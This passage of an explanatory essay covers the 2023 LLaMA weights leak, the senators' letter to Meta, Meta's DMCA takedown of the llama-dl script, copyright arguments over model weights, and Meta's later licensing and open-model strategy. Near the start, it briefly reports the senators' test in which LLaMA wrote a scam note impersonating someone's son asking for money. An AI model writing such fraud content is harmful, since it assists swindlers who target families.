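In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They said Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given how little it had done to protect the files, and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risks. They asked how Meta had assessed those risks and what it had done to prevent abuse.

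The senators compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded to a request for a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote the note. The example is real enough but doesn't show much, since a swindler can write such a note unaided in a couple of minutes. The danger depends on how much more fraud people can commit with LLaMA than with the tools they already have, which the senators did not estimate.

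Their complaint about risk assessment is stronger, and it doesn't depend on LLaMA having hurt anyone. Meta's researchers had tested the models for toxic language, social bias and false statements before the release. But before letting thousands of people copy the files, a company would need to know how useful the model would be to someone trying to commit a crime, and tests of what a model tends to write don't measure that.

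A company that releases weights has to get that judgement right the first time, because it can't recall them. Presser's concession makes this more serious, because he thought models might become dangerous within ten years but didn't claim to know which would be first. Even if LLaMA was harmless, that doesn't show that a stronger model is safe to release. Someone has to test the stronger model for the particular harm in question before its weights are out.

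## Could Meta take the weights back, and why did it later give models away?

On 20 March 2023, sixteen days after Presser announced llama-dl, a company working for Meta sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, asking it to take the project down. By then, people had been running LLaMA on laptops for ten days.

### How a takedown works

A website that hosts other people's files could be liable for any that infringe copyright. A single claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, according to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. The DMCA shields a site from this liability if it follows a fixed procedure. The copyright owner sends the site a notice that identifies the work and the address of the copy. GitHub quickly disables a project if the notice covers all of it, but if the notice covers only part, GitHub first gives the user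 about one business day to change or delete that part.

The user can reply with a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the site removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification. They must also give their name, address and telephone number and agree that a US federal court can hear the case, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. GitHub then restores the project unless the copyright owner files a lawsuit within 10 to 14 days. GitHub checks that both sides have completed their paperwork properly, but it doesn't judge who is right.

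A copyright owner with a weak claim can therefore get a project removed for about two weeks. If the user is willing to risk being sued, the owner has to go to court to keep it down longer.

### The notice against llama-dl

Meta began sending takedown requests within days of the leak. Vice reported at the time that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had made one public and warned users not to upload the weights.

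A firm called OpSec Online sent the notice against llama-dl. In it, Meta (2023) claimed to own the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, and accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of it. The word "facilitating" mattered because llama-dl contained no weights; it was a short script that fetched them from Presser's storage at Cloudflare. The absence of weights wasn't a complete defence for Presser, because helping people to infringe can itself break copyright law. But Presser could be liable for helping only if copying the weights was an infringement.

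Many GitHub users had made their own copies, or forks, of llama-dl. GitHub normally acts against a fork only if the copyright owner lists it. If a project has more than 100 forks, GitHub may instead accept a one-sentence statement that the sender has reviewed a representative number of them and believes that most or all of the forks infringe. OpSec used GitHub's suggested sentence word for word, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's.

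The notice had no effect outside GitHub, and at least one mirror of llama-dl was on a private server. Meta could send Cloudflare a separate notice about the stored files, but the torrent had no host to notify. Meta also could not delete copies already downloaded. Newcomers without llama-dl had to use the slower torrent.

Presser had thought Meta would leave people like him alone. On the project page, he compared LLaMA with StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia had released for non-commercial use. A website called Artbreeder used it anyway, and Nvidia never seemed to care enough to stop it. He warned only people who planned to charge for access to LLaMA that they might hear from Facebook's lawyers. But Meta took action against his script, even though it was free.

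### Can anyone own the weights?

A draft counter-notice dated 31 March appeared online. It begins with someone's instruction to a language model to write a reply arguing that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. The model's answer follows, with blanks for the sender's name and address. The answer gives four arguments of very uneven quality.

It argued that LLaMA could not be copyrighted because it learned from public data, most of it in the public domain. But US copyright covers a piece of writing as soon as the author writes it down, so most of the web pages Meta used were under copyright even though anyone could read them, and so were many of the books. Presser had made Books3 from the library of a pirate site, and according to a report quoted by Copyhype (2024), Meta admitted in court in January 2024 that it had trained LLaMA on portions of Books3. Even if all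 the data had been in the public domain, it wouldn't follow that LLaMA could not be copyrighted. A modern translator of Homer owns the copyright in the new translation, for example, although the original is in the public domain.

Meta couldn't easily claim the weights as a collection of other people's texts either. In their law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley pointed out that the United States has no separate right in databases. Copyright can cover the selection and arrangement of a collection if they are creative enough, but most developers gather and filter their data largely automatically.

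The draft also relied on the rule that copyright does not cover facts or ideas. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns copyright owners that facts, "including data", are generally not copyrightable. But an encyclopedia full of facts is still copyrighted, because its authors chose the words. To argue that LLaMA's weights are not, one would have to show both that the model learned facts and that nobody chose the numbers in which it stores them.

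The next argument was merger. If there are only one or very few ways to express an idea, courts won't protect the expression, because that would give its author control of the idea. This fits LLaMA badly, because there are a great many ways to write down what the model learned. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same text would produce different weights that worked about as well. One HN reader later observed that Meta couldn't reproduce one of its own models exactly. Swapping two of a model's internal units, along with their connections, also gives a different file that produces the same output.

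The draft's best argument was that the weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and courts have repeatedly refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. But the defendants in those cases had generally copied part of a program, such as its interface, and written the rest themselves. People who download LLaMA copy all of it, and courts do treat copying a whole program as infringement, even when the copy is in machine code that people can't read.

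Henderson and Lemley thought weights differed from machine code in how they are made. A programmer writes a program, and another program translates it into machine code, so the machine code still reflects what the programmer wrote. With weights, developers choose the data and the training method, but the training procedure sets the billions of individual values.

The draft leaves out a related argument, that copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it wouldn't register material a machine produced without creative input from a person. It compared a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist". Henderson and Lemley thought the same reasoning could apply to training, where people have no more control over the details than they do when prompting, and concluded that weights probably can't be copyrighted in most cases. In 2025 a federal appeals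 court confirmed that copyright requires a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its creator.

Meta could reasonably reply that a camera records every detail of a photograph automatically, yet photographers own their pictures because they chose the subject, the pose and the light. Meta's researchers made choices too, such as how much text to take from each source. But they made those choices to get a more capable model, which is a functional aim, and no particular number in the file reflects anyone's taste.

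HN readers were still arguing in late 2025 about whether copyright covers model weights. mitthrowaway2 thought it could go either way, and compared weights to an MP3, which copyright clearly covers even though a machine makes it by compressing something larger. But copyright covers an MP3 because people wrote and performed the music. If weights are compressed text in the same sense, the comparison helps the people who wrote the text, not Meta. In November 2023, however, a federal judge called it "nonsensical" to describe the LLaMA models as adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, in a ruling that Willison (2023) quoted.

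Another HN reader found it odd that so many hackers accepted AI companies' ownership claims before any court had settled them. Whether Meta held copyright in the weights mattered because a contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. Approved researchers had accepted Meta's licence, but someone who simply downloaded the torrent had not, so without copyright Meta would have had few legal grounds to act against them.

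### Presser's page comes back

According to a Business Insider report summarized in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the affected user filed a counter-notice telling GitHub that the material didn't qualify for copyright protection, GitHub restored it, and Meta doesn't appear to have taken further legal action. The same argument appears in the draft of 31 March, but it isn't clear whether the user sent that text. Presser's page was readable again by November 2025.

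Meta might have stayed silent even if it thought its claim was good. A lawsuit would have been expensive and unpopular, and winning it wouldn't have removed the torrent. Losing might have established that anyone could copy Meta's models. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued to enforce the terms on its models.

In early 2024 several writers pointed out that Meta was on both sides of the copyright argument. According to the same Business Insider report, which Copyhype (2024) also quoted, Meta had joined Google and Microsoft in arguing to the Copyright Office for the free use of copyrighted text in training. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can own a work and also believe that the law lets it train models on other people's. But Meta had used Presser's collection of pirated books and then invoked copyright to take down his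 script, which made the company hard to sympathize with.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued over this training. The judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 because its use of their books was highly transformative and the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that it would dilute the market for them, according to passages quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman. The ruling concerned training data, not who owns the weights. In 2026 the authors were still pursuing a claim about Meta's uploading of books, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's latest legal wheeze is to insist that pirating books is fair*.

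### From Llama 2 to Muse

Four months after the notice and six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use. Its licence had two unusual limits. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. The licence also prohibited using Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model, which the Stanford group had done with OpenAI's output.

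Meta still claimed to own its models. The Llama 3 licence of April 2024 gives users the rights in their own modifications, but "subject to Meta's ownership" of the original materials. Meta also presented its terms as a safety measure. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta mentioned that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited certain high-risk uses. Such terms are unlikely to deter fraudsters, who already ignore the law. Henderson and Lemley warned policymakers not to rely on the terms until a court had tested them, and preferred laws against particular harmful uses.

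Meta still makes some use of its licences. In May 2026 a firm representing Meta sent a legal notice to a project that distributed altered Llama models, and the project removed them, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*.

By then Meta had become less consistent about giving models away. In April 2026 it announced Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, and offered it only as a service, as Willison noted. Later that year it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. This licence is more permissive than that of any Llama model.

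### Why give a model away?

Zuckerberg explained his reasons in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had spent years building apps for phones whose rules Apple controlled, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If many companies used Llama, he expected them to produce better tools and cheaper hardware for it, which Meta could use too. Giving models away also cost Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to them.

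He also argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because weights fit on a small drive, foreign spies are good at stealing, and most technology companies were not set up to stop them. Meta's 2023 leak was good evidence for this, since it happened without any spying.

HN readers had been debating Meta's motives since at least that spring. One gave much of the credit to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had long argued for publishing research openly. Others replied that Meta deserved no praise for doing what was in its interest. A common theory was that Meta was "commoditizing its complement", or driving down the price of something people use alongside its own product. A car maker, for example, gains from cheap petrol.

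One reader objected that people don't need a language model to use Facebook. For Meta, a model is more like an ingredient, and a restaurant that finds cheap lobster has no reason to tell its competitors where to buy it. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the theory. Defenders answered that language models make videos, games and advertisements cheaper to produce, and that the makers then have to buy more advertising from Meta to compete for attention. That is possible, but another reader pointed out that machine-written spam could hurt Facebook instead.

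A simpler explanation doesn't depend on models being a complement to Meta's products. If every company has about equally good models, OpenAI loses its main product, while Meta still has its billions of users. One reader also recalled Zuckerberg saying in an interview that improvements made by outsiders could pay for themselves. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing, so a 10% saving in the cost of running models would be worth billions.

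A Google researcher had described this advantage a year earlier, in a memo that leaked in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". He thought volunteers were overtaking both companies, thanks to the leaked LLaMA weights and to LoRA, a method that made retraining cheap. He compared LLaMA with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose users had built interfaces, marketplaces and integrations with other products that OpenAI's closed generator, DALL-E, never got. He considered Meta the clear winner, because people were improving its model for free and it could put their work into its own products.

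Llama.cpp and Alpaca fit that description well. But the memo is one Google employee's opinion about Meta's position, not evidence of what Meta's executives were thinking. Meta had let anyone download most of the OPT models in 2022, and PyTorch, its widely used machine-learning software, was open source long before LLaMA. Meta might well have moved towards open models without the leak. In his letter, Zuckerberg doesn't give the leak as a reason for the change.

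### Is Llama open source?

When Llama 2 came out, one HN reader welcomed an "open model" approaching GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and posted test scores. Llama 2 scored slightly higher on the HellaSwag test (85.9 against 85.3) but much lower on a set of school science questions (64.6 against 85.2). Much of the discussion that followed was about whether developers train their models on the tests.

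By the time Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Hacker News readers were arguing about whether its models were "open". One reader went through the licence clause by clause. The Open Source Definition, which most programmers accept as the standard, forbids discrimination against particular people or uses, but Meta's licence had a special rule for very large companies, and its acceptable-use policy banned a long list of activities. The reader proposed calling such models "weights-available".

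Others disputed what the "source" of a model would be. For ordinary software, it is the code that programmers write and edit, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the training data and code. One reader called it absurd to demand these, because randomness in training would prevent anyone from reproducing the same weights. That objection applies only if the goal is an exact copy, and people might want the data for other reasons. In a later thread, a reader conceded that only about a dozen institutions could afford to retrain Llama but still thought it would be useful to see what had gone into it.

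The same reader listed models that did have open-source licences, including those from the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. The critics of Meta's wording were right about the licence. The distinction also affected businesses, because those that built on Llama had to check their use against Meta's rules, while those that built on Qwen under Apache 2.0 mostly didn't.

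In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on the Chinese model Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap. Some members of Congress saw Chinese AI as a security risk. In June 2025 a bipartisan group had introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

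Such a law could only limit who uses the models, because Congress can't recall weights from people's computers any more than Meta could. Two senators had criticized Meta in 2023 for letting a model leak, but in 2025, a month after the bill, the White House published an AI Action Plan that set out to encourage American developers' open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download.
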